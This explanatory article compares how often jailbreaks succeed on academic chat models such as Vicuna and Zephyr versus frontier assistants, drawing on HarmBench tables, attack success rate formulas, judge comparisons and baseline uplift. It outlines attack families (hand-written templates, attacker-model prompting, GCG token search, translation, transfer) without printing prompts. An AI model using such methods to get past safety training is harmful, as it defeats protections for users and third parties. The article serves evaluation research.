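# Jailbreak susceptibility of academic chat models compared with frontier assistants

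## What is being compared, and how is a jailbreak's success measured?

Chat models such as ChatGPT begin as base models, networks trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning, a much shorter second round of training, turns a base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It often also teaches the model to refuse requests for malware, weapons or harassment. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers have published many jailbreaks since 2023 and have tried them on both academic chat models and frontier assistants.

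Academic chat models, such as Vicuna, Zephyr and Tulu, are open base models fine-tuned with small, published recipes. Anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network does. Frontier assistants are the deployed chat models of leading developers, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Their developers usually keep the weights private and put a lot of work into safety training. Researchers often develop jailbreaks on academic models because they are cheap to run and open to inspection, but far more people use frontier assistants, so it matters how far results on one group carry over to the other.

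### Three academic recipes

A team of students and advisers from UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released Vicuna in March 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model by Meta, on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post their exchanges with ChatGPT. Training the version with 13 billion parameters (13B for short) took one day on eight processors and cost about $300. In the announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team mentioned filtering out some inappropriate samples but described no safety training, and conceded that the model had "not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety". Any refusals Vicuna gives probably come from the ShareGPT data, since a model that imitates ChatGPT's answers will also imitate some of its refusals.

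*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a standardised comparison of 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. It includes Zephyr and a later version of Vicuna, 1.5, which is built on Llama 2 instead of the first LLaMA. It does not include Tulu 2.

Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly released models, trained Zephyr in two steps from Mistral 7B, a base model by the French company Mistral (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). The team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, which GPT-3.5 had generated. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four model answers each, which GPT-4 had scored on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. The team treated the best-scoring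 answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. No human labelled the data, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 processors.

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they had not considered safety, including whether Zephyr produces harmful outputs or illegal advice. This was partly a choice. In Hugging Face's model card, *zephyr-7b-beta*, the developers report that removing the "in-built alignment" of the two datasets (presumably refusals and disclaimers from ChatGPT) raised the model's score on a chat benchmark. They add that this makes the model likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. Vicuna's developers, by contrast, left in whatever caution ChatGPT had passed on.

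Tulu 2 is the work of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit, and the University of Washington. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes, from 7B to 70B, on 326,154 examples. Roughly a third came from ShareGPT, and the rest from human-written instructions, collections of academic tasks and text that GPT models had generated. Some versions then went through DPO with Zephyr's settings and Zephyr's preference data. In AI2's *Model Card for Tulu V2 DPO 7B* the developers caution that the Tulu models "have not been aligned to generate safe completions" during that step, and that no filter screens their responses. (*Tulu 3*, the 2024 successor, has newer base models and a longer series of training stages.)

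Similar recipes can still produce very different models. On ToxiGen, which tests how often a model produces toxic text, Ivison and colleagues found rates of 64.0% for Zephyr, 0.6% for GPT-4, and 7.0% for the 7B Tulu 2 before DPO and 0.5% after. Zephyr and Tulu 2 share their preference data, so the gap probably comes from the base model or the first round of fine-tuning. No one tries to defeat the model in this test, so Tulu 2's 0.5% is not evidence that it would withstand a jailbreak.

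"Academic" here means that a model was built from an open base model with modest data and a training budget within reach of a university group, regardless of who employed its developers. Such models can still include some safety work. Koala, a Berkeley chatbot released the same spring as Vicuna, had adversarial prompts in its fine-tuning data, which its developers included to improve safety.

### Frontier assistants, and an open model with heavy safety training

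Developers of frontier assistants report two kinds of work that are missing from the recipes above. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour before release so that the developer can fix it. In safety training, the developer fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests, commonly by reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Mazeika and colleagues describe both as extensive for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the first three Claude releases they tested and Gemini Pro. Their description summarises what the companies have reported, and outsiders cannot rerun the training as they can Zephyr's.

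Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chat version of Llama 2, belongs to neither group. Its weights are open, but Meta trained it against several rounds of manual red teaming. It is the most useful control in the comparison because it shares its base models with Vicuna 1.5 and Tulu 2, so any difference in resistance between models of equal size must come from fine-tuning.

Refusal that developers train into the model is a model-level defence. Mazeika and colleagues also count the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, as one. A system-level defence adds safeguards around the model without changing it, most often a filter that screens the user's input or the model's output. For a while, LMSYS ran OpenAI's moderation filter in front of its online Vicuna demo, but anyone who downloaded the weights got the model without the filter.

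The effects of training and filtering are harder to separate in frontier assistants than in academic models, which are nearly always tested without filters. Mazeika and colleagues tested the OpenAI models through an API that, to the best of their knowledge, had no filters. The APIs for Claude and Gemini had filters that customers could not switch off. A low jailbreak success rate on Claude therefore reflects both training and filtering, and an outside tester cannot tell how much each contributed.

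### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ in the access they need. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights, typically to compute how a small change in the input would alter the probability of a given output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the input on one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the target, which may require only one query.

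Outsiders cannrun white-box attacks on a model whose weights are closed. A researcher can use white-box methods on Vicuna but can attack GPT-4 only by query or by transfer. A table of results that includes the strongest white-box methods will therefore have blanks in the GPT-4 row. Those entries are blank because nobody without GPT-4's weights has been able to try the attacks, so they are not evidence that GPT-4 would resist them.

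The attacks also differ in how somebody, or something, composes the input:

- Hand-written templates are texts by human authors into which the attacker inserts a request. Many circulated on the web before researchers collected them, and they need only black-box access.
- With prompts written by an attacker model, a second language model does the composing. In PAIR and TAP, two methods of this family, it reads the target's replies and revises its attempts, while in PAP it rewords the request according to a list of persuasion techniques.
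- Automated token search leaves the wording to an algorithm, which swaps tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) until the target becomes likely to comply. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the best-known example and needs white-box access to the model on which the search runs.

Some methods combine features of more than one family. AutoDAN, for example, starts from hand-written prompts and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. Other methods are simpler than those in any family, such as translating the request into a language with little training data.

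HarmBench's GCG-Transfer attack is a token search that Mazeika and colleagues ran jointly on two Vicuna and two Llama 2 Chat models before applying the results to every target. Its TAP-Transfer attack uses prompts that an attacker model wrote against GPT-4. GCG-Transfer on Vicuna and TAP-Transfer on GPT-4 are therefore not really transfer attacks, because each was developed on the model it is tested against.

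The baseline for all of them is the harmful request made directly, without a jailbreak. This baseline matters more for academic models than for frontier assistants. If a model would have complied with the direct request, the jailbreak did not bypass a refusal, and the definition of a jailbreak hardly applies to a model that nobody trained to refuse. A model without safety training may still refuse some requests, though. Mazeika and colleagues note that Mistral 7B Instruct, for which they found no specific safety measures, still refuses egregious requests.

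### The attack success rate

Nearly every study reports its results as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attempts after which a judge finds that the model attempted the harmful behaviour. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, slightly simplified:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y)

Here y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and x_1 to x_N are the inputs the attack produced to elicit it. The target model is f, and f(x_i) is its response to x_i. The judge c compares each response with y and returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The sum of these results divided by N is the share of successes. The formula covers a single behaviour. A benchmark with many behaviours checks each response against the behaviour requested and averages all the results.

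In a hypothetical test of 200 harmful requests, each with one jailbreak input, the judge scores 150 of an academic model's responses as 1 and 30 of a frontier assistant's. The success rates are 75% and 15%. If direct requests succeeded 40 times on the academic model (20%) and twice on the assistant (1%), the jailbreak added 55 percentage points to the academic model's rate and 14 to the assistant's.

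The ASR also depends on how a paper counts multiple attempts at the same request. Suppose the attacker sends the assistant five different inputs for each of 200 requests, and the judge scores 150 of the 1,000 attempts as successes. By the formula, the ASR is still 15%. But many papers count a request as broken if any of its inputs works. The 150 successes could be spread over as few as 30 requests, with five each, or as many as 150, with one each, so the same responses could be reported as an ASR anywhere from 15% to 75%.

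In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the attack is no better. They also sent 50 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases found at least one success for all 50 requests, while a stricter judge did so for half of them. A single refusal from a heavily trained model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, at least where the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

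Mazeika and colleagues avoid that variation by having each open model always choose the most probable next token. They also fix the length of the responses, because they found that length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier papers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on rates that do not measure the same thing. ASRs from different papers therefore should not be subtracted from one another, though two from the same paper usually can be if both models got the same number of attempts and the same judge.

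### What counts as success

The judge may be a person, a rule or a classifier, and it needs a standard. In HarmBench, a response counts as a success if the model exhibits the requested behaviour or clearly tries to, even if its code has bugs or its harmful answer comes with warnings. A response does not count if it merely discusses the request, is very short or vague, or contains harmful text on another subject.

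Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to keep a model's safety separate from its ability. If they had required correct answers, a weak model would have looked safe merely because it was weak. ASR therefore measures willingness rather than the harm done. A useless set of instructions from a 7B academic model and an accurate set from GPT-4 each count as one success, so a large gap in ASR between the two need not mean an equally large gap in danger. The model with the lower ASR could even be the more dangerous one. HarmBench makes an exception for copyrighted text, where the model must actually reproduce the passage, and the rates are much lower.

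Other judges use different criteria. Keyword matching, used in many early papers, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) argue that researchers have often exaggerated how well their jailbreaks work because they lacked a good benchmark. They built an evaluator that scores how useful the response would be. They also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, which means many apparent successes contain little of value.

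Nguyen and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and a newer open model, Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests each. They judged the results with keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The language model gives a refusal zero and scores any other response as (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so a response rated 3 on both scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

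The table gives the ASR in per cent for four of the attacks, first on Llama 2 and then on Vicuna.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 92 / 100 | 50 / 80 | 2 / 6 |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 26 / 92 | 0 / 18 | 22 / 100 |
| Attacker model (PAIR) | 88 / 96 | 60 / 44 | 8 / 34 |
| Token search (GCG) | 34 / 90 | 4 / 36 | 18 / 34 |

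Averaged over the three models, translation succeeds 96.0% of the time when measured by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time when measured by the StrongREJECT instructions. Part of the gap arises because Vicuna had only translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 responses that the researchers checked by hand. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, although they give no help with the request.

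A judge's mistakes also distort the safer model's results more. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 20 as a success and makes no other errors. A model that complies with 10 requests out of 200 will be recorded as having about 20 successes, twice the true number. A model that complies with 150 will be recorded as having 152 or 153. Such errors make frontier assistants look worse than they are and shrink the ratio between the two groups' success rates.

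Vicuna's jailbreak rate is higher than Llama 2's in 22 of 24 comparisons across eight attacks and three judges, with one tie and one reversal. Changing the judge rarely changed which model appeared easier to jailbreak, even where it moved the rates by 90 points. This ranking is more reliable than the individual rates, which deserve little weight because each is based on only 50 requests and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

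## How much more often do jailbreaks succeed on Vicuna and Zephyr than on frontier assistants in HarmBench?

In HarmBench, the attacks that Mazeika and colleagues could run on every model succeeded about twice as often on Vicuna as on GPT-4, and about three times as often on Zephyr. These ratios depend a good deal on which attacks and requests are included in the average. HarmBench came out in February 2024 and tested models from 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced every frontier assistant in it. The comparison is still useful because it used the same attacks, requests and judge for Vicuna, Zephyr and the leading assistants of the time.

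### How the benchmark works

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated jailbreaks, and the comparisons in those papers rarely overlapped. They also merged the near-duplicates in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests released with GCG in 2023, and found only 58 distinct behaviours.

HarmBench has 510 behaviours. To write them, the team first condensed the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, and then composed requests that would break a law or a widely held norm. They removed or reworded requests that many people might make for good reasons, since a developer might quite properly want a model to answer those. The result has four parts:

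- 200 standard behaviours, which are short requests that need no further material.
- 100 contextual behaviours, in which the request refers to a passage of text that comes with it.
- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for the text of a book or song.
- 110 multimodal behaviours, which come with an image. Vicuna and Zephyr take only text, so these have no bearing on the comparison.

HarmBench tested 24 open and 9 closed models with 18 attack methods from 12 papers, counting the direct request as a method.

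HarmBench limits every answer to 512 tokens so that the measured success rate converges. Length has a large effect under phrase matching. If a model opens with two agreeable sentences and then declines, a tester who cuts the answer off after 50 tokens finds no refusal phrase and records a success, while a tester who lets the answer continue finds the refusal and records a failure. Earlier papers used different lengths, so they could report different rates for the same attack on the same model. Mazeika and colleagues also replaced phrase matching with a judge that depends less on length.

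That judge is Llama 2 13B Chat, fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, the team collected 10,000 to 15,000 responses from a range of chat models, had GPT-4 classify them, and added the cases where the classifier and GPT-4 disagreed to the training data. On a set of about 600 responses with human labels, the final classifier agreed with the human verdict 93.2% of the time (94.5% on standard behaviours and 90.5% on contextual ones). GPT-4 with the judging instructions from the PAIR paper agreed 88.4% of the time, and AdvBench's phrase matching agreed 69.9% of the time.

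HarmBench also tested the judges on responses designed to be misclassified. Some opened with a refusal and then complied, and others were harmless paragraphs on unrelated subjects. Phrase matching classified 45.2% of the first kind and 28.2% of the second correctly, compared with 95.7% and 98.0% for HarmBench's classifier.

The classifier has an error rate of nearly 7%, but most of the errors do not seem to be refusals counted as successes. Errors of that kind would seriously distort the score of a model that almost never complies. Claude 2 scored exactly zero in three columns of the table below, which would be very unlikely if the classifier often counted refusals as successes.

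### The results on standard requests

The published text results have sixteen columns, one for each of fifteen attacks and one for the direct request. Eight of the attacks use internal information from the target model, such as its weights or the probabilities it assigns to words. Mazeika and colleagues could not run these on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a fair average must use only the other eight columns.

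The table gives the ASR in per cent on the 200 standard behaviours. In the Zero-Shot attack, a language model writes the inputs without feedback from the target. The months identify OpenAI's 2023 model versions. The paper does not report the last column, which is a plain average of the eight rates.

| Model | Direct request | Human templates | Zero-Shot | PAP | PAIR | TAP | GCG-Transfer | TAP-Transfer | Average |
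|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 83.4 | 79.3 | 31.1 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 74.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 47.5 | 27.8 | 16.4 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 83.7 | 78.4 | 51.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 | 46.9 | 18.4 | 16.1 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 79.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June) | 16.5 | 25.9 | 20.3 | 10.8 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 45.6 | 79.9 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 7.0 | 1.5 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 21.0 | 81.9 | 26.7 |
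| GPT-4 (June) | 10.0 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 38.5 | 43.7 | 14.0 | 66.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 35.6 | 39.0 | 15.6 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 16.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On average, the jailbreak success rate is 26 percentage points higher on Vicuna 7B than on the June version of GPT-4, and 50 points higher on Zephyr. The gap with GPT-3.5 is smaller, at 13 points for Vicuna 7B and 9 for Vicuna 13B. The rate on Vicuna 7B is about 70 times the rate on Claude 2, but so few jailbreaks succeed on Claude 2 that a handful more or fewer would change this ratio drastically.

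The average counts the direct request as an attack. Excluding it changes each average by less than five points, but direct requests alone succeeded 83.0% of the time on Zephyr, which suggests that the jailbreaks had few refusals to overcome.

Public weights alone do not explain why Vicuna is easy to jailbreak. Llama 2 7B Chat also has public weights and was built from the same base model, but jailbreaks succeeded on it an average of 4.4% of the time, compared with 51.0% for Vicuna. Llama 2 Chat was also far harder to jailbreak than GPT-4, a closed model.

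The gap between Vicuna 7B and GPT-4 depends heavily on the attack. Vicuna's rate is twelve times GPT-4's with the human templates, but only about one and a half times as high with TAP, which writes new prompts for each target and revises them as it goes. People had found many of the templates by trying to get past closed assistants and had shared them publicly, so OpenAI had the opportunity and the motive to train against them. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5's rate under the templates fell from 25.9% for the June version to 2.7% for the November one, while its rate under GCG-Transfer rose from 45.6% to 55.8%. Vicuna was a finished research release that nobody was patching, which probably explains part of its higher rate under the templates.

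An attacker can also choose the attack that works best on a given model. The most successful shared attack for each model has a success rate of 83.7% on Vicuna 7B, 79.4% on Vicuna 13B, 81.9% on GPT-4 Turbo, 79.9% on GPT-3.5 and 66.8% on the June GPT-4. Vicuna and GPT-4 Turbo are nearly equal on this measure. Zephyr is a little higher, at 88.4%, while Gemini Pro (39.0%), Llama 2 7B Chat (16.8%) and Claude 2 (2.0%) are much lower. GPT-4 resisted more kinds of attack than Vicuna did, but an attacker who picked the right one could expect to succeed on either.

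### What the missing columns would add

The eight-column comparison arguably understates how susceptible academic models are to jailbreaks. Attackers can download Vicuna's weights, so its white-box results should count even though GPT-4 has none to compare them with.

Those results do not change much for Vicuna. GCG, run directly on each model, succeeded on 90.0% of the standard behaviours for Vicuna 7B, 87.0% for Vicuna 13B and 90.5% for Zephyr. But the best shared attacks had already reached about 80% or more on all three models, so access to the weights could add little. Three other attacks that use the weights, the older token searches PEZ, GBDA and UAT, did worse on Vicuna 7B than the direct request. As a result, Vicuna 7B's average over all sixteen columns is 53.4%, only slightly above its average of 51.0% over eight.

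Access to the weights made far more difference on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had heavy safety training. The best shared attack reached 16.8%, while GCG reached 34.5%, about twice as much. When a model resists the attacks outsiders can run, a white-box attack has more room to do better. Leaving out white-box attacks may therefore understate the vulnerability of GPT-4 and Claude more than it would have understated Vicuna's, though Mazeika and colleagues had no way to test this.

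### Attacks developed on Vicuna and on GPT-4

GCG-Transfer was developed on Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, and TAP-Transfer on GPT-4, so the two attacks could bias the comparison in opposite directions.

For GCG-Transfer the effect on Vicuna looks smaller than one might fear. Vicuna 7B's rate of 83.7% is high, but Mistral 7B Instruct, which played no part in the search, had a rate of 84.3%. Orca 2 7B, a Microsoft research model built on Llama 2, played no part either and was at 82.4%. Meanwhile the two Llama 2 Chat models that did take part had rates of only 16.8% and 13.0%. Developing the attack on Vicuna may still have widened the distance to GPT-4, where the same inputs succeeded 14.0% of the time, but nothing in HarmBench separates that effect from GPT-4's safety training. (Why such inputs carry over to other models at all is a different question.)

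TAP-Transfer is harder to interpret because it differs from ordinary TAP in both its target and its judge. For ordinary TAP, HarmBench searched for prompts against each model separately and used the open model Mixtral 8x7B to judge the attempts, because closed models cost more. For TAP-Transfer, it used GPT-4 as both target and judge, then reused the resulting prompts on other models. The reused prompts succeeded more often than the tailored ones on more than half of the models, which would be strange if only the target mattered. On Vicuna 7B, the success rate rose from 67.3% with TAP to 78.4% with TAP-Transfer, and a better judge during the search is a plausible reason.

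But the rate rose much more on the OpenAI models, by 40 points on GPT-4 Turbo, 28 on the June GPT-3.5 and 23 on the June GPT-4, compared with 11 and 8 on the two Vicunas. It fell by 6 points on Gemini Pro and from 7.0% to zero on Claude 1. A better judge alone should not have produced gains so concentrated in one company's models. The prompts probably exploited weaknesses shared by OpenAI's models, although the Vicunas' rates also had less room to rise.

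Under TAP-Transfer, GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna 13B are effectively tied, with success rates of 81.9% and 79.4% in the table. These rates fit 163 and 158 successes out of 199 requests. The total may be 199 and not 200 because, according to the notes to *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024), the public archive of the outputs, a small fraction of the test inputs had not finished generating due to problems with certain models. A rate of about 80% on so few requests has a margin of error of five or six points in each direction. The attack was also developed on GPT-4, so the comparison is poor evidence that a frontier assistant is easier to jailbreak than a model that cost a few hundred dollars to fine-tune.

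Dropping both columns tests whether they distort the overall comparison. Over the remaining six, Vicuna 7B averages 41.0%, Vicuna 13B 37.6%, and the June GPT-4 19.7%. Vicuna 7B's average is 2.05 times GPT-4's with the two columns and 2.08 times without them, so the two advantages roughly cancelled out. Zephyr's average is three times GPT-4's with the two columns and 3.6 times without them.

Other choices by Mazeika and colleagues lower the rates for every model. They acknowledge that replacing closed models with Mixtral can weaken the attacks that relied on those models. They had to use a simpler version of PAP because its inventors had not released the model they fine-tuned to reword requests. The PAP rate is also an average over five rewordings of each request, so someone who tried all five would probably succeed on more requests than the table suggests. These choices matter most for the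 models with the lowest rates, which show only that these particular attacks, some of them simplified, mostly failed.

### Filters around Claude and Gemini

The filters that the team could not remove from Claude and Gemini also affect the ranking. If a filter blocks an exchange, no harmful answer reaches HarmBench's judge, and the attempt counts as a failure, as it would if the model had refused. Comparing Claude's rate with GPT-4's is therefore what Chouldechova and colleagues call an apples-to-oranges comparison.

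The filters make Gemini Pro's place in the ranking especially doubtful. Its average of 20.1% is a little below GPT-4's 24.9%, but a filter that stopped one in five otherwise successful attacks would be enough to produce that difference between two equally well-trained models. The comparison with Vicuna is safer, because a filter would have to stop more than half of these attacks to account for the whole gap.

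Claude 1 has an eight-column average of 4.4%, the same as Llama 2 7B Chat, which has no filter. Training alone could therefore explain a rate as low as Claude 1's, although a filter may also have contributed. None of the unfiltered models with ordinary safety training averages as low as Claude 2 and 2.1, which are both under 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues had good reason to exclude filters from the study where they could, because a fair test of a filter needs attacks designed for it. Without such attacks, it is unclear whether the filter is strong or simply untested. The same caution applies to the filters they could not remove. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) later overturned Claude 2's near-zero result with attacks adapted to each model. It reported success on all 50 of its requests, though with a different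 judge.

### Requests that come with context

The standard behaviours make up half of the text requests. Results in the same eight columns differ noticeably for the other half, as these averages show (in per cent, rounded).

| Model | Standard | Contextual | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75 | 82 | 9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 51 | 64 | 1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 47 | 58 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June) | 38 | 55 | 10 |
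| GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 27 | 35 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (June) | 25 | 52 | 12 |
| Gemini Pro | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A contextual request might supply a factual paragraph and ask the model to rewrite it as misinformation. Every model in the table complied with such requests more often than with standard ones. The June GPT-4's rate rose from 25% to 52%, while Vicuna 13B's rose only from 47% to 58%, so the gap between them shrank from 22 points to 6. The November version of GPT-4 complied much less often than the June version, and its rate stayed well below Vicuna's.

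The contextual requests are arguably closer to the misuse that developers worry about. One member of the team spent up to ten minutes per request searching Google for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and 20 of HarmBench's contextual ones, and found answers to half of the AdvBench requests and none of the contextual ones. AdvBench requests often ask for information that a user could find by searching, whereas contextual requests ask for work on specific material. This very small test suggests that the June GPT-4's advantage over Vicuna was smallest on the requests where a model's help would have been hardest to replace.

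For copyright, the order is partly reversed. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro reproduced protected text more often than Vicuna 7B, which did so only 1% of the time. This is the only part of HarmBench where the model has to succeed at the task rather than just attempt it. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller models are often incapable of reciting the passage, so Vicuna's low rate is not evidence of restraint.

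The type of harmful request that succeeded most often also varied by model. It was misinformation on Llama 2 and the GPT models, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs on Baichuan 2, a Chinese chat model, and Starling, an open model trained partly for harmlessness. Two models with the same attack success rate may therefore be failing on requests of very different severity.

### Training mattered more than size

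Vicuna and Zephyr are small models, but their size probably doesn't explain why they are easy to jailbreak. HarmBench compared six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, under four attacks and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, although earlier work had suggested that larger models are harder to break.

The eight-column averages for Llama 2 Chat and Qwen also barely change with a tenfold increase in model size. Llama 2 Chat averages 4.4%, 5.7% and 4.8% at 7B, 13B and 70B. Qwen, a family of chat models by the Chinese company Alibaba, averages 38.3%, 35.0% and 36.4% at 7B, 14B and 72B. Among models with 7 billion parameters, by contrast, the average ranges from 4.4% for Llama 2 Chat to 74.6% for Zephyr.

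Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and procedures affect jailbreak susceptibility far more than model size does. The best evidence comes from models that share a base model. Meta, LMSYS and Microsoft each fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time on Meta's Llama 2 Chat, 51.0% on LMSYS's Vicuna 1.5 and 57.9% on Microsoft's Orca 2, whose developers did not explicitly consider safety in their fine-tuning. Following the same reasoning, Mazeika's team trained its own model, R2D2, from Zephyr's base model to resist GCG.

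Safety training does not always make a model much harder to jailbreak. The developers of Baichuan 2 filtered its training data, red-teamed the model and applied reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness, yet its two versions have average attack success rates of 41% and 46%, not far below Vicuna's. Koala's developers included adversarial prompts in its fine-tuning data, but its averages are 56% and 55%, slightly worse than Vicuna's, though Koala has an older base model. Whether a developer did safety work is evidently a poor predictor of how often jailbreaks succeed, and HarmBench has too few models with well-documented training to show which kinds of safety work made the difference.

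The finding about size is also limited because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published the sizes of their models, which may be well outside the range the team could examine. Size could conceivably account for some of GPT-4's advantage over Vicuna. But Llama 2 7B Chat resisted these attacks better than GPT-4 did, so a small model was not necessarily easy to jailbreak.

HarmBench's 33 models included no version of Tulu, so it provides no direct evidence on the third academic recipe. Results for related models don't help much, either. Tulu 2 shares its base model with Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna 1.5 and its preference data with Zephyr, but the averages for those models cover almost the whole range from 4% to 75%.

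## How much of that success would have come from simply asking?

Nearly all of the success on Zephyr would have come from simply asking. Zephyr complied with 83.0% of HarmBench's standard requests when Mazeika and colleagues asked directly, and with 83.4% when they used hand-written jailbreak templates. Vicuna 13B complied with only 13.5% of the direct requests but with 87.0% under GCG. Both models look easy to jailbreak in a table of success rates, but only Vicuna had many refusals for a jailbreak to overcome.

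Uplift is the ASR under an attack minus the ASR on direct requests. GCG's uplift on Vicuna 13B is 87.0 − 13.5 = 73.5 percentage points, while the templates' uplift on Zephyr is 0.4 points. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity the Resilience Gap, and calculate it as the rate of safe responses to plain prompts minus the rate under attack. They also argue that baseline safety and robustness to jailbreaks are related but separate, so a model with a weak baseline may degrade less under attack than a model with a strong one.

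### Vicuna, Zephyr and the models between them

The table gives the ASR in per cent on the 200 standard behaviours, with the uplift in percentage points. GCG has no results for the closed models.

| Model | Direct request | Human templates | Uplift | GCG | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 | 46.9 | +33.4 | 87.0 | +73.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 47.5 | +26.0 | 90.0 | +68.5 |
| Koala 13B | 29.5 | 39.8 | +10.3 | 83.0 | +53.5 |
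| Koala 7B | 49.5 | 31.6 | −17.9 | 82.5 | +33.0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 50.5 | 64.0 | +13.5 | 85.5 | +35.0 |
| Starling 7B | 65.0 | 76.3 | +11.3 | 89.0 | +24.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74.0 | 75.3 | +1.3 | 75.0 | +1.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 83.4 | +0.4 | 90.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November) | 35.0 | 2.7 | −32.3 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June) | 16.5 | 25.9 | +9.4 | – | – |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 11.1 | −0.4 | – | – |
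| GPT-4 (June) | 10.0 | 3.9 | −6.1 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 7.0 | 1.5 | −5.5 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

GCG succeeds at similar rates against the eight open models in the table, from 75% to 91%, but the models respond very differently to plain requests. Vicuna 13B refused or failed to comply with more than six in seven, while Zephyr did so with about one in six. This is likely because Vicuna's developers left ChatGPT's refusals in the training data and Zephyr's developers removed them.

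Koala, OpenChat, Starling and SOLAR fall between the two. Koala 13B is closest to Vicuna, while Koala 7B and OpenChat complied with about half of the direct requests. Starling's developers built it from OpenChat and trained it with a reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness, yet it complied with more direct requests than OpenChat did (65.0% compared with 50.5%).

SOLAR is nearly as compliant as Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues found no specific safety measures in its training but note that it refuses egregious requests. Its 74.0% compliance suggests that it refused only the worst of HarmBench's requests.

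Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found an even higher mean ASR of 85.7% without a jailbreak for Dolly, an earlier open model licensed for commercial use. Their questions included milder matters such as legal opinions and political lobbying, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Zephyr's 83.0%.

### Vicuna refused about as often as some frontier assistants

Vicuna 13B complied with 27 of the 200 plain requests. The November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 70, a difference far too large to be chance. Vicuna 7B complied with 43, also fewer than that version of GPT-3.5. The June GPT-4 complied with 20 and Gemini Pro with 23, close enough to Vicuna 13B that a different sample of requests might have reversed the order. Someone who tested these models only with plain requests could have concluded that Vicuna 13B, a cheap academic fine-tune, was about as safe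 as GPT-4.

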